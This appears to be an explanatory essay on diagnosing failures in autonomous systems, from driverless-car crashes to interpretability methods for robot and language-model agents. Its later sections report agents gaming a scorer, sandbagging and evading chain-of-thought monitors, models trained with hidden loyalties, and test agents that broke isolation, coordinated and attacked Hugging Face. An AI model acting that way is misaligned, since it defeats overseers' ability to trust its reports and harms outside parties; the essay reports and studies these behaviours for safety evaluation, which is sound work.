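*Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (Tate, 2019) is a short paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government. It uses the example of a vehicle that hits a tree. The damage looks the same whatever the reason for the crash, but the repair depends on the reason. The last two columns of the table below are illustrations.

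| Reason | What a record of the decision would show | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Did not see the tree | No object at that position | Sensors or detection software |
| Did not recognise it | An object labelled "tall grass" | Training data |
| Did not know that trees are impassable | A tree, marked as ground the vehicle can cross | World model |
| Planned badly | An obstacle, and a path that runs into it | Path planner |
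| Chose to hit it | A predicted collision, ranked above something worse | Possibly none |

A vehicle that hits a tree to avoid a child may have made the best choice available. A developer who saw only the damage and changed the software to give avoiding trees a higher priority could make the next accident worse.

Tate argues that testers must measure a system's "thinking" as well as its performance, because nobody can test every situation. If they find that the system consistently acts for the right reasons, they can expect it to behave well in a new situation.

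The opposing view is that only outcomes matter for safety. A crash harms a pedestrian however the car reached its decision, and human drivers get licences without anyone examining how they think. Waymo defended itself partly on these grounds when it recalled its cars for passing stopped school buses. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says that updated software made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, and that they have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do.

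Outcomes are the right measure of the total risk from a system in steady use, because a record of the system's reasoning can't put an upper limit on its accident rate. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a certain kind of accident, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of such accidents is below about 3/*n* per mile. After 100 million miles, that limit is 3 accidents per 100 million miles.

But the figure applies only to the software and conditions that produced it. Waymo's fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The following month, Waymo released the software that led to the recall, so the miles already driven could not have revealed the fault. A count of collisions would have missed it even afterwards, because Waymo knew of no collisions caused by it. Tate is therefore right that testers need the reasons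 to predict what a system will do in new conditions and to choose a repair. They also need outcomes, since a car can reason correctly and still fail to stop in time because its brakes are worn.

### What to record

Cognitive instrumentation means recording a system's internal perception, reasoning and selection so that testers can see why it acted. For a driverless taxi, the record might include:

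| Stage | What to record | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Raw signals and any sensor faults | A second sensor in the same place |
| Perception | Each object's position, speed, label and confidence | Measured positions, and labels assigned by people |
| Reasoning | Predicted movements, and conclusions such as "blocking a bus" | What the other road users did |
| Selection | The options considered, their scores and the deciding rule | The written requirements |
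| Action | Commands to the brakes and steering, and the car's movement | The chosen option |
| Remote help | The question, the pictures sent, the answer and the delay | The actual scene |

Testers need a record of the options the system rejected as well as the one it chose. Otherwise they can't tell whether a car's software never evaluated stopping or evaluated it and ranked it too low. They also need the software version and a common clock for all the entries. At 40 mph, a clock error of 0.2 seconds shifts the car's recorded position by 3.6 metres, which can look like a perception fault.

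Recording everything can take too much storage. If a taxi's sensors produce 1 gigabyte per second, they produce 28.8 terabytes in an eight-hour day. A record of 200 objects, with 100 four-byte numbers for each and ten updates per second, takes only 23 gigabytes over the same day. The taxi could keep that record all day and save the raw signals only around notable events, such as hard braking. However, a taxi that drives past a stopped school bus without slowing never brakes hard, so it should also save some raw signals at random times.

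The Department of Defense guidebook recommends building recording tools into the system, displaying where it is uncertain, and changing its surroundings to see how its internal state responds. It warns that the tools add cost and complexity, that the amount of data can overwhelm testers, and that testers may still not understand an AI component from the records.

The guidebook also states that "resources are lacking" for cognitive instrumentation, and refers readers to a 2019 paper on explainable AI. Sparrow and colleagues called such instrumentation an open challenge in 2018, and seven years later the department evidently found few tools to recommend. Some companies may have good private tools. Waymo's school-bus filing describes what its software had concluded when the car moved, which would be hard to establish without internal records.

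### Comparing the world model with the truth

To check perception, testers need to know what was there. On a closed site, they can survey the fixed objects and put satellite receivers on the moving ones. For recordings from public roads, people usually have to label the objects by hand, and they may miss anything the sensors missed.

Engineers also have to translate the system's record into terms a person can check. Sparrow and colleagues expect this to be difficult, because a machine's world model is typically nothing like a person's. The machine may also need different information for a task than a person would use, so a record that looks strange is not necessarily wrong.

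Only some errors in a car's world model affect its decisions. A car that records an oak as a beech will avoid it just as well, but one that places the tree a metre too far to the left may hit it. Testers can identify the errors that matter by starting with an accurate world model, adding one error at a time and checking whether the car's decision changes.

If a car makes a bad decision, testers can use the following procedure to tell an incorrect world model from an incomplete one:

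1. Correct every entry that contradicts the scene, without adding new kinds of information, and run the decision again. If the car now acts well, its world model was incorrect.
2. If it still acts badly, look for two situations that need different actions but produce the same accurate record. If they exist, the world model is incomplete, because no rule could choose correctly in both.
3. If there seem to be none, look for the fault in reasoning or selection.

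Step 2 would detect a car that records the presence of water but not its depth. The car should drive through 5 cm of water and stop for 50 cm, but its record would be the same in both cases.

A world model can also be incomplete because its information is too coarse. Sparrow and colleagues point out that knowing it has rained in the past week is less useful than knowing it has been raining for half an hour. They recommend looking early for missing kinds of information, because adding it may require a new sensor.

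If perception is at fault, engineers still need to find out whether the algorithm or the training data caused the error. In an example from Sparrow and colleagues, a program that learned to recognise cats only from pictures of house cats and tigers may not recognise a cougar, even though its design and code are sound. Engineers can add pictures of cougars and train the same algorithm again. If that doesn't help, they can try another algorithm on the same pictures.

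This is harder for rare events. Developers often repeat the few examples they have to give them more weight in training. The test sets then tend to look alike, so a good score may mean only that the program has learned the peculiarities of those examples.

### A label that kept changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Before the investigation had finished, Sparrow and colleagues listed several possible explanations, which they stressed were speculative. The car might have mistaken her for something harmless, such as a plastic bag, misjudged her position, or predicted that she would be out of the way in time. It might also have identified the hazard but left the response to the safety driver.

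The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, could be more specific because it had the car's records. Its 2019 final report reconstructs what the software recorded, and the table gives a simplified version.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or other, alternating | Stationary, or along the next lane |
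| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using Herzberg's earlier positions to predict where she would go. It also treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. The sensors had tracked her as she steadily crossed the road, but until the last moments the software predicted that she would stay out of the car's path.

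The software finally recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but then held back its response for a second. Uber had added this delay to keep the car from reacting to false alarms. When the software recognised the danger, the car was travelling at about 43 mph and was about 23 metres from her. By a rough calculation, if it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, it would still have hit her, but at about 15 mph instead of 39 mph.

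The records therefore show problems at every stage. Perception never produced a stable label, reasoning discarded evidence of her movement, and action selection was delayed. Misidentification was on Sparrow and colleagues' list, but the loss of her earlier positions would have been very hard to guess from outside the system. Even a correct label might not have been enough, because the NTSB found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing the road away from a marked crosswalk.

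The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety management. So an investigator's probable cause can differ from the software fault that engineers need to repair.

Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through a revised version of its software. It told the NTSB that this version would have identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking about 4 seconds before impact. Since Uber had changed several parts of the software, that result alone does not show which change led to the earlier response.

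### Replaying failures with corrected inputs

To separate the effects, testers can replay recorded failures and correct one stage at a time:

1. Replay each failure without changes, and set aside any that do not recur.
2. Replace the output of perception with the truth and leave the rest of the software as it was.
3. Also replace the predictions with what the other road users actually did.
4. Count the failures that remain after each replacement.

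Suppose that 40 failures recur. With correct perception, 12 remain, and with correct prediction as well, 5 remain. These counts do not necessarily mean that perception caused 28 of the failures (70%), prediction 7 (17.5%) and the later stages 5 (12.5%).

Those shares depend on the order of replacement. Suppose the testers also correct prediction without correcting perception, and find that the 40 failures divide as follows:

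| What prevents the failure | Failures |
|---|---|
| Correct perception, but not correct prediction alone | 18 |
| Correct prediction, but not correct perception alone | 4 |
| Either of them alone | 10 |
| Only both together | 3 |
| Neither, even together | 5 |

If the testers correct perception first, they attribute 18 + 10 = 28 failures to perception and 4 + 3 = 7 to prediction. If they correct prediction first, they attribute 4 + 10 = 14 to prediction and 18 + 3 = 21 to perception. The share attributed to prediction doubles from 17.5% to 35%, although the software and the failures are the same.

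When a failure involves two errors, the one that testers blame can depend on the order in which they correct them. Suppose a car fails to brake because it judges a pedestrian to be farther from the kerb than she is and also predicts that she will stand still. If correcting either error would make the car brake, the testers will attribute the failure to the one they correct first. If the car needs both corrections, they will attribute it to the one they correct second.

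Averaging the two orders gives 24.5 failures for perception and 10.5 for prediction, but the table is more useful for planning repairs because it shows that perfect perception alone would prevent 28 failures and perfect prediction alone would prevent 14. To produce the table, testers have to replay each failure four times: unchanged, with only perception corrected, with only prediction corrected, and with both corrected.

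Forty failures are also a small sample. Wilson's formula gives an interval of 55–82% for the share that correct perception would prevent, and the uncertainty is larger if many of the failures happened on the same street.

Perfect prediction is an unrealistic standard. If a cyclist swerves without warning, a replay that supplies her future path will prevent the collision, even though no system could have predicted the swerve. To better estimate how many failures an improved predictor could prevent, testers can instead supply the probabilities a careful observer would have assigned at the time.

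A recording also becomes unreliable once the replayed car acts differently from the real one. If it brakes earlier, the recorded driver behind it will not react and may appear to run into it. From that point on, testers need simulated drivers that respond to the car.

Errors can also cancel each other out. A car that brakes too late may stop in time because it places every obstacle 2 metres too close. Correcting its perception would then cause a collision. Testers should therefore also replay successful trips with the correction applied, to see how many would fail.

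The 5 failures that remain after both corrections may come from bad selection, the brakes or an incomplete world model. Accurate entries in the world model don't help if the system has nowhere to store other information it needs. In some of these failures, there may have been no safe option left. Sparrow and colleagues want diagnosis to identify such cases so that engineers don't spend time on problems they can't fix. In their example, a radar may be unable to distinguish a stationary target from the objects around it.

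Testers can use the same method on a language-model agent. If the refund agent pays too much, testers can replay the case with a correct order record, then add a correct statement of the customer's request, and see when the payment becomes correct. A single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no separate perception output to replace, so testers need other ways to examine it.

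### Why Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses

Waymo's school-bus recall shows how a change to one stage can make an older feature dangerous. In its 10 December 2025 filing with NHTSA, the company said it had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions.

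After that change, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car would then drive on to clear the path, even though the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The feature had been in the software before, but according to Waymo this behaviour appeared only with the new release.

The first event that Waymo traced to the fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm retracted. On the same day in Atlanta, a car came out of a side street, stopped for a bus, and then drove around the front of it near children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media coverage of the Atlanta incident. The two accounts describe the car's movements differently, and it is unclear from them whether they concern the same event.

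Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while studying a rise in the number of cars passing stopped buses. The company installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and later recalled 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault. Schools had counted more incidents, though not necessarily with the same cause. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email of 24 November, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented.

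Waymo left the cause field in its recall filing blank, but its description of the defect largely explains what happened. The filing establishes that the mistaken conclusions followed a change in prediction, and that the fix stopped cars from putting getting out of the way above staying still for a school bus. The rest is inference. Perception had probably worked, because the cars were already yielding to the buses. The failure then needed both a mistaken prediction and a rule that let the car act on it, so correcting either should have kept the car still.

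The order of replacement would matter here too, but for prediction and selection instead of perception and prediction. Testers would give all the credit for preventing the failure to whichever of the two they corrected first. Changing the priorities is probably the better repair, because it should still work if a later release makes prediction worse again. Waymo has not published replays that would confirm this.

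Developers could look for such faults by comparing how often a car's old and new software reach each internal conclusion. Suppose that in replays of 1,000 school-bus encounters, the old software concludes twice that the car is blocking a priority vehicle, and the new software concludes this 30 times. Engineers could investigate the increase before cars used the new software on public roads, even if nobody had thought to retest the feature.

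The same outward behaviour recurred after the fix, this time with a person involved. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. It then sent a remote helper the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

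The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so it is too early to blame the helper. The public account omits why the car requested help, what pictures the helper received and how clear they were. It also omits whether the car had detected the flashing lights itself and then followed the helper's answer instead. Sparrow and colleagues warn that some failures come from how a person and a machine work together, not from either one alone.

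Testers could replay the encounter with the answer changed to "Yes". If the car stays where it is, the wrong answer was necessary for the failure. They could then show the original pictures to other trained helpers. If only one in 50 answers "No", the original helper probably made an individual mistake, but if 20 in 50 do, the pictures or the wording of the question need to change.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall's fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. NHTSA also wants to "identify the causes" of the later reports, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had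 made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that a query is not a finding that the fix failed, and that the total number of incidents is hidden from the public, which makes "most" hard to interpret. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and almost a year passed between the fix and the query. If there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the following twelve, 60% would have come after the fix, even though the rate fell from 10 a month to 2.5. If the reports are accurate, Waymo's cars kept passing stopped buses after the fix, but it may still have removed the intended fault.

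Waymo's reply has a similar weakness, because someone has to issue a citation, and no one did for the company's first known event. Being better than human drivers is also not a demanding standard here, as five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin on 12 January. To judge the fix, NHTSA would need the number of school-bus encounters before and after it, and a record of the decision in each incident. The record would show whether the car had again concluded that it was blocking the bus, which would mean the fix was inadequate, or had followed a helper's wrong answer, which would need a different repair.

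### An officer hidden from view

The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that a Waymo recall in November 2026 followed a collision in which a car obeyed a traffic officer, who was then temporarily obstructed. The car may have lost track of the instruction. Waymo completed the software update for this on 6 November. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

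The fullest account, AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, is a second-hand summary of Waymo's filing. On 8 May 2026, an officer signalled the car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic briefly hid the officer. The junction then looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies' interpretation is that the car "apparently forgot" the order.

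Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces Waymo's report of what is probably the same crash, in Austin in May. The Waymo car stopped at a junction where police were directing traffic, and "after cross traffic cleared, proceeded into the intersection". An officer had directed the other car to enter. Waymo's report gives no reason for its car's decision and doesn't mention an order to stop.

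At least four explanations fit these accounts. To compare them, testers could have an officer stop the car on a closed track, then hide the officer behind a lorry for different lengths of time.

| Explanation | When the car moves on the track | What its record would show |
|---|---|---|
| It forgot the officer | When the officer is hidden, even briefly, and the junction is clear | The officer's entry disappears |
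| The order expired | Only after the officer has been hidden for a certain time | The officer remains, but the order ends |
| It ranked a clear junction above the order | When the junction clears, even with the officer in view | The order remains, but driving on scores higher |
| It had stopped only for the traffic | When the junction clears, even with the officer in view | No order |

If the car dropped the officer from its world model or let the order expire, it would have lost information that was still relevant. This would resemble the fault in the Uber car, which discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions when it changed her label. The repair would be to keep an officer's order in force until an officer cancels it or the car confirms with a person that it no longer applies.

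The last two explanations predict the same behaviour on the track, so testers would need the car's internal record to tell them apart. If the record contains no order, the developers should improve the recognition of hand signals. If it contains an order that the car overrode, they should give the order a higher priority, because better recognition would not help.

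## Examining learned networks and agents' stated reasoning

Engineers can check whether a car still had an officer's order on record only if its software stores orders as separate entries. Many newer systems, including the robot arms in the LIBERO tests, have no such entries because a single neural network turns camera images directly into actions. The network does this by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, in one layer after another.

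Training adjusts the network until the robot's movements resemble those in the training examples, but it doesn't make any particular number stand for "bottle" or "stop". Information about one object is usually spread over many activations, and each activation helps to represent many things. Even if testers saved every activation from a failed run, they couldn't simply look up whether the robot had missed an object.

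Testers can find out which inputs affected the action, what they can predict from the network's activations, and whether changing the activations changes the action. Only the last directly tests what caused the action. Language models also write out their reasoning, which testers can read, but they need some idea of how far to trust it.

### Attribution maps

An attribution map assigns each part of the input a number that measures its influence on the output. The simplest method uses the gradient ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*, the rate at which the score *f* of the chosen action changes as pixel *xᵢ* changes. Suppose a car that runs on a single network stops for a traffic officer, and the map is bright over the officer and dark everywhere else. The car was probably responding to something in the bright area, but the map doesn't show whether it recognised the hand signal or would have stopped for anyone in a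 reflective jacket.

Gradients can also miss a cause completely. Suppose the officer's raised hand (*x₁*) and a stationary lorry ahead (*x₂*) are each enough to make the car stop, so that *f* = min(1, *x₁* + *x₂*). When both are clearly visible, *x₁* = *x₂* = 1, and a small change in either leaves *f* at 1, so the map gives both zero influence. Covering only one with a grey patch also leaves *f* at 1, so testers would have to cover both.

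A convincing saliency map may have little to do with what the network learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some popular methods produce nearly the same map when the network's weights are random. Those methods mostly pick out edges in the image, and their maps look sensible because objects have edges. Testers should repeat the calculation on a randomised copy of the network and distrust any method whose map barely changes.

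Testers can check a map by covering the bright area and running the system again. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) masked part of the workspace in the images that a two-armed robot received. Its success rate fell from 100% to 10% on a cube-transfer task and from 78% to 20% on an insertion task. The robot may have needed what was behind the mask, or the mask may have disrupted its behavior because ordinary training images contain nothing like it. To tell which, testers need runs with an equally large mask over an unimportant area.

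### Probes

A probe is a small model that testers train to predict a fact about the situation from the network's activations. It is usually linear, so its prediction depends on a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, *w*·*h* + *b*, where *h* is the list of activations, *w* their weights and *b* the constant.

Suppose testers want to know whether the car retains an officer's order after a lorry hides the officer. They could record the network's activations at several hundred such moments, half with an order to stop and half without. They would then train the probe to predict from the activations whether there was an order, using some streets for training and others for testing. If it predicts well on the new streets, the information is still in the network in a form that is easy to extract.

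Testing the probe on separate streets is essential because its accuracy on the training examples is uninformative. With 1,000 activations and 500 examples, a linear probe can usually fit even randomly assigned labels perfectly. Testers should also train the same kind of probe on an untrained network, which still passes on much of the information in the image. If that probe does nearly as well, the original result is weak evidence of what the car learned. If officers tend to stand next to traffic cones, the probe may be detecting the cones, so the test should include junctions with cones but no order from an officer.

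Even a sound probe can't show that a network uses the information the probe detects. Grant and colleagues trained probes on five robot models, and those on the later layers identified the kind of instruction a model had received (correct, empty or negated, for example) with over 99% accuracy. But when the instruction was empty, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 96% of runs on tasks where the scene makes the goal fairly obvious. When π0.5 was told *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs.

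The researchers conclude that the models use the instruction only when they can't work out the goal from the scene, but their figures support a weaker claim. On the same group of tasks, an empty instruction cut π0.5's success rate from 91.0% to 31.6%, and the smaller SmolVLA's from 89.2% to zero. Some of these failures may have occurred because an empty instruction is unusual, but the models clearly differ in how much they depend on an instruction.

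### Changing the activations of a maze-solving network

In an intervention, testers change some of the network's activations while it runs but keep the input the same. If the action changes, those activations can affect it.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the agents that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent sometimes went to the corner and sometimes to the cheese. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose, three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point where the paths divided, predicted the choice with 82.4% accuracy. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. The agent's choice was therefore not entirely random, and it was more likely to go for cheese that was close.

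The researchers then examined a 128-channel layer about halfway through the network. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. In 11 channels, the activations were high where the cheese was. To test whether this was more than a correlation, they replaced the activations in these channels with ones from another maze.

Replacing the channels' activations with those from another maze changed the agent's most likely move in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% is a control that measures the disturbance from copying activations between mazes, so the remaining 29 percentage points are probably due to the position of the cheese. The channels may also have mattered in the other 60% of mazes, because two positions of the cheese often call for the same next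 move.

The researchers could also partly steer the agent by setting a single activation to a high value, as though there were cheese at that spot. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese from the maze and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of each move along the direct path to the chosen square. It was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. On a path of ten moves, those averages give a 1.3% and a 2.6% chance of going straight there. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it that the researchers didn't find.

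Examining the network showed that the agent that ran to the corner could still locate the cheese, which experiments on behaviour alone could not have shown. A developer who knew this could see in advance that making the agent better at detecting cheese might not help.

### Swapping activations in a robot arm

Grant and colleagues applied the same idea to entire runs of a robot. They recorded π0.5's activations while it did one task, then showed it a different scene with a different instruction and overwrote its activations with the recorded ones at every step:

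*H*(task B, step *t*) ← *H*(task A, step *t*)

The arm followed the path from the recorded run. Its movements were closer to task A's than to task B's 99.6% of the time, and it completed task B in only 2.6% of runs. If the activations stood for something like "pick up the bowl", the arm should have looked for the bowl in the new scene.

They repeated the experiment on a real arm that could put a soft toy in a bowl or stack two blocks. The table shows how often the arm did the recorded task instead of the one it was told to do.

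| | Recorded: stack blocks. Told: toy in bowl | Recorded: toy in bowl. Told: stack blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No change | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random change of the same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

The random change is an important control because almost any large disturbance will stop a robot from doing its task. Only the recorded activations made the robot do a specific different task. The researchers then moved the object 10–15 cm from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm reached for the old position and closed on empty air, or picked up the wrong block if one was there.

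Grant and colleagues don't have enough evidence to support their view that this explains why such robots fail when someone moves an object slightly.

The researchers overwrote activations near the end of the network, where it has already computed most of the movement, so the intervention is much like replaying the movement itself. When they did not overwrite any activations, the real arm reached for the moved object, so the network's earlier layers must have located the object and passed on new coordinates. The experiment shows that the last layers work with positions rather than objects, but it does not explain why the earlier layers sometimes supply the wrong position.

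The rates for other models also depend on how the researchers counted. They left out steps in which the movements resembled both tasks about equally. These made up 0.3% of steps for π0.5 but 60% for a model called X-VLA. Without these steps, the rates for π0.5, X-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT are all above 96%, but with them the rates range from 52.8% to 99.6%.

Removing activations can make part of a network seem more or less important than it is. When Grant and colleagues switched off any single layer of X-VLA, its success rate fell to zero. This shows only that the network doesn't work with a layer missing, not that every layer contains the goal. Switching off single features (patterns of activity that they had matched to concepts such as a type of motion) had no effect in 28% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. Those features may be irrelevant, or others may carry the same information.

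Testers can also strengthen a pattern instead of removing it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) found internal directions linked to concepts such as speed, and used them to change how robots moved in simulation and on a real arm. This shows that a pattern can change a robot's speed, but not that it made the robot move fast on a particular occasion. To show that, testers would have to remove the pattern from that run and see whether the robot slows down.

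In the example of the car and the hidden officer, researchers could copy activations from a moment when the officer is signalling "stop" into the moment when the lorry blocks the car's view. As a control, they could copy activations from a moment when the same officer, in the same place, is waving the car on. If the car stays put only in the first case, it had probably not retained the order to stop.

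### What a language model writes about its reasons

A language-model agent usually writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it acts. This text is an output of the network and may omit what determined the action, even though it resembles the decision record that a robot's network lacks. It is most informative when a task is too long for the model to do without written intermediate steps, because the answer then depends on them. On an easy question, a model can reach an answer in some other way and write a plausible justification for it.

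Researchers test this by planting a hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. Pick out the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of these mention the hint in the written reasoning.

Some models switch answers by chance, so the count needs a correction. Suppose that out of 100 questions with four options, the model switches to the hinted answer 30 times and to one of the two remaining options 10 times. If chance switches are spread evenly, chance explains about 5 of the 30 and the hint caused about 25. If the model mentions the hint in 10 of the 30 cases, its disclosure rate is about 40% (10 of 25), not 33% (10 of 30).

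In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints in 25% of the cases in which it used them, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now well out of date. A chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use one. Following a hint takes hardly any reasoning, so the results don't show that a model could hide a complicated plan.

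Researchers use "monitorability" to mean whether someone reading an agent's stated reasoning would notice misbehaviour. For safety, this often matters more than whether the reasoning is complete. Gizmodo reported that a mid-2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published on 3 September 2026, the day GPT-6 Astra was released, reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information and better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. In tests that pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the fuller system card as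 calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

Forkast reports that chain-of-thought controllability rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in Astra, and calls this an improvement. For anyone who relies on the reasoning text as evidence, it is a setback, because a model that can control what it writes in its reasoning can also leave things out. The score only measures what the model is able to do, though. OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no sign of Astra hiding reasoning in unrelated text.

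OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, based partly on a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. But the drop in flags may partly reflect the monitor catching a smaller share of misbehaviour. Suppose the older model misbehaves in 100 tasks and the monitor catches 80, while the newer one misbehaves in 80 and the monitor catches 40. Flags would halve, but misbehaviour would fall by only a fifth. OpenAI says its monitoring covers the model's whole run and not only its chain of thought, so the real improvement may be larger than in this example. Measuring it would require checking a sample of unflagged runs by other means.

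The reason for the decrease is unclear. Astra's looped design runs some of the network's layers repeatedly, which lets it do more calculation between written words. Forkast links this to less legible reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed more by the precedent than by the effect on Astra, since other companies might take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI itself says the results show that auditors need methods that don't depend on the chain of thought.

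### Looking for an aim that someone has planted

Testers can measure how well such methods work by trying them on a model with a known aim. In an audit exercise, one team trains a hidden aim or habit into a model, and another team or an AI investigator tries to find it.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 language models to test tools for uncovering hidden behaviours. Each model has one of 14 such behaviours, such as flattering the user or being secretly loyal to a country, and doesn't admit to it when asked. An AI investigator examines the models using tools the researchers choose. The tools that helped most used other language models to write many different prompts for the model under investigation. This is probably because a hidden loyalty shows only when the right subject comes up, and varied prompts cover more subjects.

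Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the models. It was easier to find in models that had learned it from invented documents than in those that had learned it from demonstrations, and more thorough training not to confess made it harder still to find. An audit method's success rate therefore means little without a description of the models. It also needs a baseline, because an investigator guessing at random from the list of 14 behaviours would be right about 7% of the time.

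In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain tests, and another team could not reliably tell which they were. The second team couldn't identify the deceptive models by studying their answers because they convincingly imitated a weaker model. Briefly training a model on the test task, even with a single correct example, brought out its full ability. But this sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

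The honest models are valuable in that design because, without them, an investigator who suspected every model would never make a false accusation. A harder problem is that a planted aim may differ from one that develops by accident in ordinary training. It might be easier to find because the training that produced it was narrow, or harder to find because someone also trained the model to deny it.

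### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, investigators had to work out why AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had deliberately given the agents a motive to do so. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

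Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude that the agents seemed to be mainly seeking information about the program that would score their work, and were less interested in stealing solutions.

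Some of the evidence came from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full chain of thought. The investigators used an AI model to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
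| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These figures alone don't show which reason was the main one, because at least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the top two reasons. The model classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of agents and solutions or records as the main motive for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and they think the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

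The agents' actions provide better support. Many knew that their tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct secret strings, so they had little need to steal them. They didn't submit the strings, because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a string obtained by the wrong route. They then spent days working on ways to fool the scorer, and this work led to the attack.

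The belief was false. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by handing in the strings. An observer who knew how the scorer worked but saw only the agents' actions would have found the attack pointless, and might have inferred that the agents wanted to damage Hugging Face. Their chain of thought showed the mistaken belief that explained their behaviour.

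It also makes it unlikely that the agents mistook the attack for part of their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators checked 10 to 30 transcripts and found many such remarks, but no agent that had concluded the attack was allowed.

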